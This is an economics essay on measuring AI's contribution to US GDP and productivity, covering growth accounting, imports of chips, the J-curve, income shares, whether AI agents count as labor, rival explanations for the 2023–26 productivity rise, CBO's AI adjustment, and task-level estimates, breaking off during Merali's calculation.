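Many businesses pay for AI as a service instead of owning the equipment. GDP counts only each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms, so that the AI service isn't counted twice. Suppose a law firm with sales of $1 million starts paying an AI company $50,000 a year. If the law firm does no more work than before, its value added falls by $50,000, the AI company's rises by $50,000, and GDP stays the same.

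Suppose a law firm with $1 million in sales spends $50,000 on an AI service that lets the same lawyers handle 10 percent more cases. Its sales rise to $1.1 million, and GDP rises by $100,000. Half of this increase is the AI company's value added, which pays for its newly hired staff and new servers, so growth accounts attribute it to labor and capital. The other half is extra value added at the law firm. Because the firm has the same staff and equipment as before, this half goes into the residual, even though the firm invented nothing.

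An AI company's revenue is a poor guide to AI's contribution. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output. Gross output includes sales to other businesses, so one can't simply add it to GDP. The benefit to customers may also be much larger or much smaller than what they pay.

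### AI investment and imports in the third quarter of 2026

Imports complicate the link between AI investment and GDP, which is the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. When an American business buys $100 million of foreign chips, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, so GDP doesn't change. The imported chips don't reduce growth, because the subtraction only removes foreign production that statisticians have already counted under investment.

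US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.4 percent. In that estimate, investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and software investment at 9.6 percent, as Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. But real imports also rose at a rate of 19.7 percent, and Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes most of the increase in the trade deficit to chips and related products.

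The revision raised both the amount that investment in computers and software added to growth and the amount that imports of computers, parts and semiconductors subtracted. In the new figures, the two amounts are about equal, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). This comparison leaves out data center construction. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) notes that including it would not change the overall picture for the years up to 2025 that have data.

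*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimates how much the data center boom has raised the level of GDP. By the third quarter, annual spending on computers, communication equipment and data center construction was above its 2015–22 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending went to imports, including close to 90 percent of the spending on computers but about 10 percent of the spending on construction. That leaves 0.25 × 1.3 ≈ 0.3 percent of GDP in domestic production. The Federal Reserve's main economic model, which also allows for changes in interest rates and further spending, gives about the same result. Including the extra spending encouraged by the boom in share prices brings the effect to about 0.6 percent.

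The estimate comes from a single model that assumes an import share, and Furman thinks the true share could be higher. It also covers only demand, so it leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. For a rough sense of scale, the November revision added 0.9 percentage points to an annual growth rate, or about 0.2 percent to GDP in one quarter, nearly as much as the estimated effect of the whole data center boom excluding the stock market.

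An imported server adds nothing to GDP in the quarter when a business buys it, because the import offsets the investment, but it counts as US capital for as long as it lasts. The full 1.3 percent of GDP, including imports, therefore counts toward capital deepening. If the servers wait a year for a building or a power connection, measured capital grows before output does, and the residual is too low until the servers are running.

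### Saved hours, free services and faster research

Sytsma cites a study of customer service in which an AI assistant raised the number of issues workers resolved per hour by 14 percent. A call center with this gain could handle the same issues in 88 hours instead of 100. If it cuts paid hours to 88, official labor productivity rises by 14 percent. With a labor share of 0.6 and no other changes, the call center's residual is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 percent, less the cost of the AI. If it still pays for 100 hours and no more calls come in, measured productivity doesn't change. Adding up the hours that people say AI saves them therefore overstates the effect on GDP unless they use those hours to produce something else.

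Novices and less skilled workers gained 34 percent in the same study, while the most experienced workers gained little. Sytsma suggests that such gains could appear in growth accounts as better labor quality, but this is unlikely in the official accounts, because a 24-year-old graduate stays in the same age and education group with or without an AI assistant. Most of the novices' gain would go into the residual, since measured labor quality would change only if AI altered the mix of workers or their relative pay. If firms responded to AI by hiring fewer young people, measured labor quality would rise simply because the remaining workers were older and better paid.

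Free AI services make the residual too low. A company that gives away a chatbot uses servers and staff, which growth accountants count as inputs, but it records no sales to the people who use it, so measured output leaves out the chatbot's value to them.

AI's effect on research may matter most in the long run, and it is the hardest to trace. Carollo and colleagues think AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development. Suppose AI helps a laboratory find a better battery material. The accounts record the laboratory's spending as investment, and if it patents the material, they also record its license income. But much of the benefit may go to car makers and power companies, whose residuals rise years later. The accounts would then show productivity growth in firms that may use little AI themselves.

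### The productivity J-curve

To use AI well, firms also have to redesign procedures, retrain staff and find out by trial and error which tasks it can do. This work is an investment in intangible capital, but statisticians mostly treat it as a running cost. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that this treatment makes measured TFP growth too low at first and too high later.

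Suppose a firm has ten employees spend a year redesigning its warehouse around AI. Their hours count as labor, but the new design doesn't count as output, so measured productivity falls. In later years the design helps the firm ship more goods, and because it isn't counted as capital, measured productivity rises by more than it should.

A simplified version of their formula is:

error in the residual ≈ u × (g_U − g_K) − n × (g_N − g_K)

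Here u is the income that intangible capital earns and n is firms' investment in new intangible capital, both as shares of measured output. The growth rates are g_U for the stock of intangible capital, g_N for investment in it and g_K for ordinary capital. Ordinary capital appears in the formula because growth accountants attribute intangible capital's income to it.

Suppose ordinary capital always grows by 3 percent a year and true TFP by 1 percent. Early in the adoption of AI, intangible investment is 2 percent of output and grows by 43 percent a year. The stock is still small. It earns 1 percent of output and grows by 33 percent. The error is then

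(0.01 × 30) − (0.02 × 40) = −0.5 points,

and measured TFP grows by only 0.5 percent. A few years later, investment has reached 4 percent of output and grows by just 3 percent a year. The stock now earns 3 percent of output and is still growing by 18 percent. The error is

(0.03 × 15) − (0.04 × 0) = +0.45 points,

and measured TFP grows by 1.45 percent. A forecaster would see productivity growth almost triple, although the true rate never changed. The error disappears once intangible capital, the investment in it and ordinary capital all grow at the same rate.

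Adjusting for intangible capital linked to research, software and computer hardware, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US TFP was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The gap therefore widened by about 0.3 percent a year. That is a sizable correction to TFP growth, but it would explain little of the 1.5-point slowdown in labor productivity growth after 2004, even if there had been no such error before then. Official TFP fell further behind over the period, which fits the early part of the productivity J-curve, but the estimates give no evidence of the catch-up that should follow.

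Brynjolfsson and colleagues found small but growing effects for AI. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports their estimate that AI-related intangible investment left about 0.55 percent of output uncounted in 2017. They infer the value of such investment from the stock market, since investors pay more for a firm with valuable assets missing from its books. But investors also pay more for monopoly profits, or because they are too optimistic. This matters now because, by Furman's calculation, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since the launch of ChatGPT. If those share prices are too high, an estimate of this kind would include the overvaluation as investment.

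The theory is also easy to defend after the fact, because a supporter can call low TFP growth the early part of the curve and high TFP growth the late part. Past delays don't much narrow down how long the early part should last. According to Chicago Booth, steam power took nearly 50 years to raise measured productivity, while computers took about 25. Sytsma notes that AI might spread faster, since firms can rent it over the internet without building much themselves.

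To test the J-curve, researchers need evidence on intangible investment that doesn't come from productivity figures or share prices, such as the hours that staff spend on retraining and redesign. Three findings would count against it as an account of AI:

- Firms spend little on reorganization while measured TFP growth is weak, so there isn't enough missing investment to explain the weakness.
- Growth in this spending slows, the stock of intangible capital keeps growing, and measured TFP growth still doesn't pick up over the following decade.
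- Firms that reorganized most in the early years are no more productive later than similar firms that reorganized less.

The second finding would be hard to interpret if true TFP growth had fallen at the same time, so the comparison between firms is probably the better test.

Current surveys can't show whether unmeasured investment is causing growth accounts to understate AI's contribution. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed US executives and found that measured gains from AI lag behind the gains executives perceive. Unmeasured investment could explain this gap, but executives may also be overrating their new tools.

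### Automation and income shares

Automation also changes the weights in the growth-accounting formula, which are labor's and capital's shares of income. When AI takes over a task, the money that paid for labor goes to the owners of software and equipment instead. Labor's share then falls and capital's rises, unless workers find enough new tasks or their pay rises enough in the tasks they keep.

A forecaster who keeps using the old shares will then misstate the residual. The error in a given year is

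(current capital share − old capital share) × (growth of capital − growth of labor)

Suppose capital's share of income rises from 0.4 to 0.5 over a decade, while capital grows by 8 percent a year, labor by 1 percent and output by 5 percent. With the old shares, inputs grow by (0.4 × 8) + (0.6 × 1) = 3.8 percent, which leaves a residual of 1.2 percent. With the end-of-decade shares, inputs grow by 4.5 percent and the residual is 0.5 percent. More than half of the apparent TFP growth came from outdated weights. Official statisticians avoid most of this error by updating the shares, but many forecasts assume a fixed capital share of about a third.

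The fall in labor's share doesn't show how much AI has raised productivity. Suppose a firm makes $1,000 of output with $600 of labor and $400 of capital, and it automates a task that costs $100 in wages. If the AI costs $95, the firm needs $995 of inputs for the same output, a productivity gain of about 0.5 percent. If the AI costs $20, the firm needs $920 of inputs, a gain of about 8 percent. Labor gets $500 either way, which is 50.3 percent of costs with the expensive AI and 54.3 percent with the cheap one, so labor's share falls more with the AI that raises productivity less.

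Labor's share of US income was at a record low in mid-2026. Even if AI had caused all of that decline, which is doubtful, the decline would not be evidence of a large productivity gain.

### Are AI agents labor or capital?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as fixing software faults or answering customers. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes AI as both capital, because firms create it through investment, and "synthetic labor", because it does work that used to require people. Current conventions do not count agents as labor. Official surveys record no hours for them, and they receive no wages, so the income they generate goes to their owners.

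Suppose human labor earns 50 percent of income, ordinary capital 40 percent and AI agents 10 percent. Hours of human work grow by 1 percent a year, ordinary capital by 3 percent, the work of agents by 50 percent and output by 9 percent. Agents already work as many hours as people do, but each hour earns much less. The table shows four ways to count them:

| Treatment of agents | Growth of inputs | Residual | Growth of output per unit of labor |
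|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, weighted by earnings | 6.7% | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| Labor, weighted by earnings | 6.7% | 2.3% | −0.2% |
| Labor, with every hour equal to a human hour | 16.5% | −7.5% | −16.5% |
| Left out, with their income credited to ordinary capital | 2.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% |

Counting agents as capital or as labor makes no difference to the residual as long as they have their own weight, because they contribute 0.1 × 50 = 5 points either way. But labor productivity grows by 8 percent when only people count as labor and falls slightly when agents count too. Output per human hour is the more useful figure for questions about living standards, because agents don't consume the output, and that is a good reason not to count them as labor.

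The residual depends much more on whether statisticians count the agents' work and how they weight it. Leaving agents out raises the residual from 2.3 to 7 percent. Counting each agent hour as an hour of human work makes the residual sharply negative, because an hour of sorting email then gets the same weight as an hour of surgery.

The growth of agents' work is hard to measure even with the right weight. Suppose a software update lets agents do twice as much on the same chips. How much of the gain ends up in the residual depends on whether statisticians adjust for quality, as with the propeller plane and the jet. Unlike a new plane, though, an update can reach every agent overnight.

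Zeytoon-Nejad points out that an AI model is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to additional users, which can create increasing returns to scale. A company might spend $1 billion on a model and then double the number of customers who use it. The extra chips needed to serve them count as additional capital, but the model counts only once, at its development cost. If the model accounts for much of the service's value, output grows faster than measured inputs and the residual rises, even though the model has not improved.

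## Whether AI caused the recent rise in US productivity

The official growth accounts have no separate entry for AI, so economists have to infer its contribution from the pattern of growth. Labor productivity in US nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported in its *Productivity News Releases*. Output rose 3.7 percent and hours only 0.1 percent, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the year to that quarter, productivity grew 2.1 percent, according to the BLS.

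The yearly figure is lower because the earlier quarters were weaker. Productivity grew at a rate of 2.1 percent in the second quarter, and the two quarters before that must have averaged about 1.4 percent. The latest figures are likely to change because BLS published them on November 5, before the revision that raised third-quarter GDP growth by 0.9 points. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to stronger consumer spending and to business investment in AI and software. If the whole revision is to the output of nonfarm business, which produces about three-quarters of GDP, and hours stay the same, productivity growth will rise to about 4.8 percent for the quarter and 2.4 percent for the year.

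BLS publishes the residual only once a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives these growth rates for private nonfarm business, in percent a year:

| Period | Output | Hours | Labor productivity | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2000–07 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2007–19 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–25 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
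| 2025 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Labor productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than from 2007 to 2019, and the residual accounts for 0.4 of those points. In 2025, total factor productivity rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to a Targeted News Service summary of the November 20 release. In 2024, it rose in 13 of 21, BLS reported in *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025).

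### Four tests of attribution

Attributing part of this acceleration to AI requires evidence on four questions:

- Did growth rise when businesses adopted AI?
- Did it rise most in the industries that use AI most?
- Is the increase about as large as AI could have produced?
- Does AI explain the increase better than other causes do?

AI could pass the timing test by coincidence, since many other things changed in the American economy after the pandemic. It could also fail the industry test despite having a real effect, for example if car makers gain from a battery material that a laboratory found with AI. The four answers together are therefore stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

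### When growth picked up

Productivity growth began to accelerate at the start of 2023 and averaged 2.7 percent a year up to the third quarter of 2025, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*. The acceleration began only weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and businesses can hardly have reorganized their work around it that quickly. Almost three years later, The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US Productivity Rebounds* still described AI adoption as limited but rising, with early signs of benefits at large firms.

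The starting date also makes the acceleration look larger. The residual fell by 1.1 percent in 2022, so growth measured from the end of that year starts from a low point and includes some recovery. Since the end of 2019, labor productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year.

The residual fell from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. If AI had caused the acceleration, growth should have kept rising as more firms adopted it. One year's change could be noise, but the productivity J-curve doesn't explain this pattern, because it predicts weak measured growth in the early years of adoption, and growth was strong in 2023 and 2024.

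A contribution from AI is more plausible in 2026, since AI systems can now do much more than they could in 2024. There is no official residual for 2026 yet. Labor productivity grew 2.1 percent over the latest year, which is about the same as the average since 2019, or slightly above it if the GDP revision carries over.

### Which industries gained

In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck, who directs the economics program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), tested whether productivity sped up in the industries most exposed to AI. He used six measures of exposure, including one based on about two million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. None of the six predicted which industries' productivity accelerated through 2024 or which industries cut hours after 2022.

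Luck concludes that AI's effects were not yet large enough by 2024 to shift productivity in whole industries. That seems right, but the test could easily have missed smaller effects. Suppose that 30 of 60 industries use AI heavily, and that productivity growth varies across industries for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between the two groups' averages then has a standard error of 3 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 0.8 points, so an effect would have to be about 1.5 points a year to stand out clearly. If AI added 0.2 points a year in the heavy-use half and nothing elsewhere, the whole economy would gain about 0.1 points, and the test would almost certainly miss the effect.

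The industry data also end in 2024, before AI agents could do much unsupervised work. The conversation data cover only what people ask a chatbot, so they may leave out AI that runs inside a wholesaler's ordering system. The AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that Luck supports, would have the government collect more data on AI and report each year on AI's effects on the labor force.

The official figures for 2025 aren't clear evidence that AI raised productivity either. Labor productivity grew by 4.4 percent in wholesale trade and 2.9 percent in retail trade, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), and hours fell in both. It rose in only 15 of 30 selected service industries. Wholesalers and retailers may well use AI to forecast demand or manage stock, but they aren't obvious places to look for its largest effects.

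Professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and computer systems design, are a better candidate for an AI effect. Total factor productivity contributed 0.3 points a year more to private business output growth in 2019–24 than in 2007–19, and BLS traces about 0.2 of those points to this group. Its work consists largely of writing, analysis and programming, which AI does well. This is probably the best evidence for AI in the industry accounts. But the 2019–24 period begins three years before ChatGPT's release, so other changes in office work, such as the spread of remote working, could explain the group's larger contribution just as well.

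### How much AI could have added

Luck finds a larger acceleration than the one in the table. He puts labor productivity growth at about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4 percent a year since 2022. An extra 1.1 percentage points a year for three years would have raised output per hour by about 3.3 percent by the end of 2025.

In the customer service study described earlier, workers with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour. If AI raised output per hour by that much wherever people used it, they would have had to use it for about 24 percent of all working hours (3.3 ÷ 14) to produce the whole acceleration. That is a large share, given that adoption was still limited in late 2025. If people used AI for 5 percent of working hours, the same calculation would give a gain of 0.7 percent over three years, or slightly more than 0.2 points a year. So AI could plausibly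 have produced part of the acceleration, but producing all of it would have required much wider use or much larger gains.

AI can also raise labor productivity through capital deepening, which the residual leaves out. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, information processing equipment, which includes computers and servers as well as medical instruments, added 0.3 percentage points to capital growth in 2024, down from 0.5 points in 2019. With a capital share of about 0.4, it added about 0.1 points to output growth in 2024. This is a rough upper limit on the contribution of AI equipment that year, because AI servers were only a fraction of the category.

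The large increase in data center spending came later. For 2025, BLS has so far sorted capital into only six broad types instead of the usual 90, so the official figures don't yet separate AI servers from trucks and factory machines.

### Surplus workers as a rival explanation

Luck's own explanation is that many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to recover, and later let their workforces shrink. Output per hour rises as idle workers leave, but only until the surplus is gone.

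In Luck's economy-wide figures, labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–19, while output grew nearly as fast as before. Capital growth also slowed, which he finds hard to reconcile with heavy investment in labor-saving technology unless the statistics miss a great deal of intangible capital. He calculates that the labor slowdown is large enough to account for the entire pickup in the residual, leaving a slightly negative contribution from technology.

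The last step is an interpretation, because the growth-accounting formula has already subtracted the contribution of hours. With a labor share of 0.6, labor growth that is 1.3 points slower reduces the amount subtracted by about 0.8 points, so the residual rises by about 0.8 points if output growth doesn't change. Productivity is then higher by definition, because firms got the same output growth from fewer additional hours, but the arithmetic can't show how they did it.

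Suppose two firms each have 100 workers and let ten go, the first because they had nothing to do and the second because AI now does their work. Both firms keep their output constant, cut hours by 10 percent and record a residual of about 6 percent, ignoring the cost of the AI. Luck would be right only about the first firm, but growth accounts alone can't distinguish the two.

His account also depends on comparing the recent period with 2013–19, when businesses were still hiring back people who had lost work in the 2008 financial crisis and hours grew fast. Compared with 2007–19, hours growth slowed by only 0.1 percentage points and output growth rose by 0.6, so faster output growth accounts for nearly all of the acceleration in productivity. Capital growth also rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.6 percent a year. But the 2007–19 period includes the deep recession that began in late 2007, so it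 isn't a neutral baseline either.

Luck thinks the current rise in productivity resembles that of 2009 more than that of the late 1990s. From 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5 percent a year, against a norm of 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, productivity jumped because hours worked fell faster than output. He also rejects a comparison with the early years of the personal computer, from 1987 to 1995, because hours were growing then and are falling now.

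Hours have been close to flat, falling 0.1 percent in 2024 and rising 0.4 percent in 2025. Flat hours don't rule out better technology. From 2000 to 2007 hours grew by only 0.1 percent a year, yet the residual averaged 1.3 percent, more than in any other multi-year period in the table. Economists later concluded that the higher productivity trend had survived the 2001 recession.

The stronger evidence for Luck's explanation comes from comparing industries. Those that kept the most surplus workers through 2021 had the largest slowdowns in hours from 2022 on, and the relationship is statistically significant. When he put surplus workers and each of the six AI measures into the same regression, surplus workers still predicted the slowdown and none of the AI measures did. If AI had been the main reason firms needed fewer people, at least one of those measures should probably have predicted the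 slowdown.

The relationship Luck reports is with hours, so it doesn't directly show that surplus workers explain which industries became more productive. Measurement error could also produce some of the relationship, even if no firm had kept surplus workers. If the surplus is calculated from an industry's hours in 2021, overestimating those hours makes the surplus look larger and the later growth in hours look slower.

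The national figures also show little sign of a large labor surplus in 2021. Surplus workers should lower the residual, but it rose by 3.9 percent that year, while paid hours grew by 5.5 percent, and it didn't fall until 2022. For a surplus to explain the full acceleration through 2025, firms would have needed to start with about 3 percent more hours than they could use. They could have reduced it gradually by not replacing people who left, but each year of strong productivity growth makes this explanation less convincing.

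### The residual after adjusting for utilization

Luck's other evidence is the utilization-adjusted series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which uses hours per worker to estimate how hard people and machines are working. Over the four quarters to early 2026, adjusted total factor productivity grew by 0.07 percent and labor productivity by roughly 2.5 percent. CSIS concludes that almost nothing is left after removing the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder.

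But utilization explains only part of the gap between 2.5 and 0.07. Labor productivity growth also reflects capital deepening and workforce skills, which together contributed 1.3 points in 2025. If they contributed about as much over these four quarters, changes in utilization account for about 1.1 points. The contribution from capital deepening could include AI servers.

This result overlaps with the evidence on surplus workers. A firm with too many workers has low utilization, which rises when they leave. If the San Francisco method works as intended, it removes much of the same effect that Luck finds in the industry data.

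The 0.07 percent figure is still the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI has already raised the residual substantially, because a real gain in efficiency should remain after the adjustment. However, one year is a short period for such a volatile series, and the method relies on a link between hours and effort that could change if firms use AI to handle busy periods instead of asking staff to stay late.

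### Fewer immigrants, or fewer counted

Hours may also have slowed because fewer people were available to work. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, while the number of jobs hardly changed, according to BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026). If firms had been laying off many workers, whether because they were surplus or because AI had replaced them, unemployment would probably have risen. An aging population and lower immigration fit these figures better than layoffs do.

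A smaller supply of workers explains why growth in hours slowed but not why output held up, though it leaves more capital for each hour of work. If labor growth falls by 1.3 points and capital growth is unchanged, capital deepening adds about 0.4 × 1.3 ≈ 0.5 points a year to labor productivity growth until investment adjusts. The smaller supply of workers shouldn't raise the residual, so it is an alternative to AI as an explanation for only part of the acceleration.

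Undercounting workers would raise both labor productivity and the residual. BLS estimates jobs from a survey of employers and corrects the estimate with state unemployment insurance records. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* points out that many employers include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they report in the survey but leave them out of the insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The correction may therefore remove people who are still working from the job count.

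If an economy has 160 million workers and a correction to its employment data wrongly removes one million of them over two years, measured hours end up 0.6 percent too low, and labor productivity appears to grow about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than it did. In March 2026 BLS lowered its estimates of hours for 2024 and 2025, though nobody knows how much of that reduction was an error. The lower estimates helped raise average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

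### The case that AI is already visible

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who developed the J-curve, read the same downward revision of employment as good news. He argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the economy had kept growing in 2025 with far fewer new jobs than first estimated. He put productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He thought firms were moving from the early part of the J-curve to the later part, when the investment pays off.

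The official figures are stronger evidence that productivity grew quickly than that AI caused the growth. BLS's first estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 showed labor productivity up 2.8 percent from a year earlier, although the 2025 average for private nonfarm business was only 2.2 percent above the 2024 average. But the residual fell by almost half in 2025, when it should have risen if firms had begun to collect the returns on unmeasured investment.

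Supporters of this view can reply that annual averages react slowly, so a change that began late in 2025 would hardly affect that year's residual. They can also note that growth has lasted longer than a typical rebound. The Productivity Institute estimates that the productivity trend has risen from below 2 percent a year in 2009–19 to 2.5 percent, which it compares with the boom that began in 1997. Growth that continues for years at low unemployment is hard to explain with idle workers, because firms eventually run out of them.

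The recent quarters also look less like a recession-style jump in productivity. Haver Analytics reported that output rose at an annual rate of 5.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and hours rose a little too. In the third quarter of 2026, a measure of private demand that excludes trade, inventories and government spending grew at a rate of 5.8 percent, according to Brown. Productivity rose in these quarters because output grew quickly, the pattern Luck associates with the 1990s. But these are only a few quarters, and GDP growth was close to zero in the last quarter of 2025.

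Strong demand may be raising measured productivity. Data center construction and rising share prices increase spending, and firms that meet the extra demand with their existing staff have a higher residual for a while. AI would then have raised productivity growth without making anyone's work more efficient. Forecasters need to separate this effect from efficiency gains because it would reverse if AI investment fell.

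Evidence from inside firms gives better grounds for crediting AI with some real gains. The customer service study compared the same kind of work with and without an AI assistant, which isn't possible with national accounts. In the survey by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, executives perceived gains, though measured gains were smaller. Neither source shows how much of the national acceleration came from AI, but both make an effect of exactly zero unlikely.

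Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump chose in January 2026 to lead the Federal Reserve, argued that productivity gains from AI would allow lower interest rates. Lawder and Cowan contrasted this with the view of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which expected AI to add only about a tenth of a percentage point a year. Warsh's argument concerns future gains, so one can accept it without believing that AI caused the acceleration since 2022. But AI would have to add much more than a tenth of a point a year to make a noticeable difference to interest rates.

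On present evidence, AI probably caused little of the acceleration in 2023 and 2024. The acceleration came too early, the gains weren't concentrated in industries that use AI heavily, and there wasn't enough AI equipment or use to produce them. For 2025 and 2026, AI could plausibly account for a few tenths of a percentage point a year, partly through capital deepening. Surplus workers, lower immigration and undercounted hours could each explain another part, and current data aren't good enough to divide the total among these causes with much confidence.

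### AI in the federal budget forecast

CBO had to choose a number anyway, and in February 2026 it added an AI adjustment to productivity in its baseline, the ten-year forecast Congress uses to judge the cost of new laws. CSIS notes that this was its first such adjustment. The adjustment is 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036, according to *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington research institute. By 2036, output would be about 1 percent higher than without AI.

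CBO expects AI to raise productivity as businesses adopt generative AI more widely, and it expects an aging population to hold growth down. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that real GDP will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, so AI would supply about one-eighteenth of that growth. AEI reports that the Trump administration expected 3.0 percent a year.

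Luck says that official forecasts now assume AI effects large enough to move whole industries, and that his tests found none. This overstates what CBO assumes. Its adjustment is a gain of 0.1 points a year, which is too small for the industry comparison to have detected. CBO also applies the adjustment to future years, when more firms will use AI, so the absence of an effect by 2024 is only weak evidence against it.

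The budget is still sensitive to small errors in forecasts of productivity growth, because they accumulate. If growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year than CBO expects, output is 0.1 percent below the forecast after one year and about 1 percent below it after ten. Over the decade the shortfalls add up to about 5.5 percent of one year's GDP, and the government loses the taxes on that income. Luck, citing CBO's analysis, puts the added deficits at roughly $300 billion over ten years. That is about 1.2 percent of the $24.4 trillion in deficits that CBO projects for 2027–36 in *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*.

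The same rule of thumb implies that deficits would be about $300 billion larger than CBO projects if AI adds nothing to productivity growth, and about $1.2 trillion smaller if AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year instead of the 0.1 CBO assumes.

Luck warns of a much larger sum. He estimates that federal borrowing over the decade would be $1.1 trillion higher if half of the slowdown in labor since the pandemic reverses, and $2.2 trillion higher if the labor-driven part of the acceleration disappears. At $300 billion for each 0.1 points, $2.2 trillion corresponds to productivity growth about 0.7 points a year below the forecast. CBO's AI adjustment accounts for only a seventh of that shortfall, so CBO's underlying productivity trend would also have to be about 0.6 points a year too high.

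## Forecasts built from task-level AI gains

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that AI will add a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is near the low end of published estimates. The highest estimate in this section is about 1.8 points a year. Most of these are task-level estimates, which add up AI's cost savings on individual tasks across the economy.

Forecasts built from task-level AI gains are the main alternative to extrapolating the residual. To make one, a forecaster needs to know which tasks AI will change, how much it will save on each, and how much of the saving will reach final output, but not what caused past growth.

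### Hulten's theorem

Economists usually do the adding up with a theorem that Hulten published in 1978. For an economy made up of industries, it is:

growth of TFP = the sum, over all industries, of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × growth of the industry's own TFP

If flour mills have sales equal to 2 percent of GDP and learn to get 10 percent more flour from the same inputs, the economy's TFP rises by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 percent. Nobody has to trace the flour through bakeries and restaurants, because the mills' sales already reflect all the demand for it.

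The version for tasks is simpler:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's costs affected × average cost saving

Suppose an economy spends $100 on production, including $5 on bookkeeping, and AI cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20 percent. The same output now costs $99, and the saved dollar can pay for about 1 percent more of everything. Businesses may also do more bookkeeping now that it is cheaper. But if they were spending sensibly before, the last dollar on bookkeeping was worth about as much as the last dollar on anything else, so shifting a little money toward it adds almost nothing to the gain.

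The theorem, like Solow's method, assumes competition and constant returns to scale. It also assumes that people whose time AI saves find other work that is worth as much. Finally, the saving has to be small, because a shift in spending that can be ignored after a 20 percent price cut may matter a great deal after an 80 percent cut.

The result is a one-time rise in the level of productivity. If businesses take ten years to adopt AI bookkeeping, the 1 percent gain adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth for ten years and nothing afterward.

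### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known use of the theorem for AI is Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2024. Acemoglu multiplied four numbers:

- 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy, are ones that AI could affect.
- Businesses will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years.
- AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost of a task.
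- Labor accounts for 57 percent of the cost of these tasks.

The product is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7 percent. Acemoglu's published figure is slightly lower, at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. He then lowered it to 0.53 percent because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he expected smaller savings on harder ones.

The 27 percent is the average of the results from two of those experiments. One was the customer service study, with its 14 percent gain. In the other, AI cut the time professionals needed for short writing tasks by about 40 percent. Both experiments tested AI systems that are now several years old.

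### The same formula with a result of 20 percent

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used the same framework and found a gain nearly thirty times as large. In his experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a financial report, analyzing a statistical test or evaluating a vendor's contract. Each worked with one of 13 AI models or with none. They earned $15 a task, plus another $15 for good work, which gave them reason to be both fast and careful.

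Leaving out the bonus, people with AI earned 81.3 percent more per minute. Newer models helped more, and each additional year of AI progress cut the time for a task by about 8 percent. Merali assumed that this would continue and used the fifth year to represent the whole decade:

1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵ ≈ 2.75

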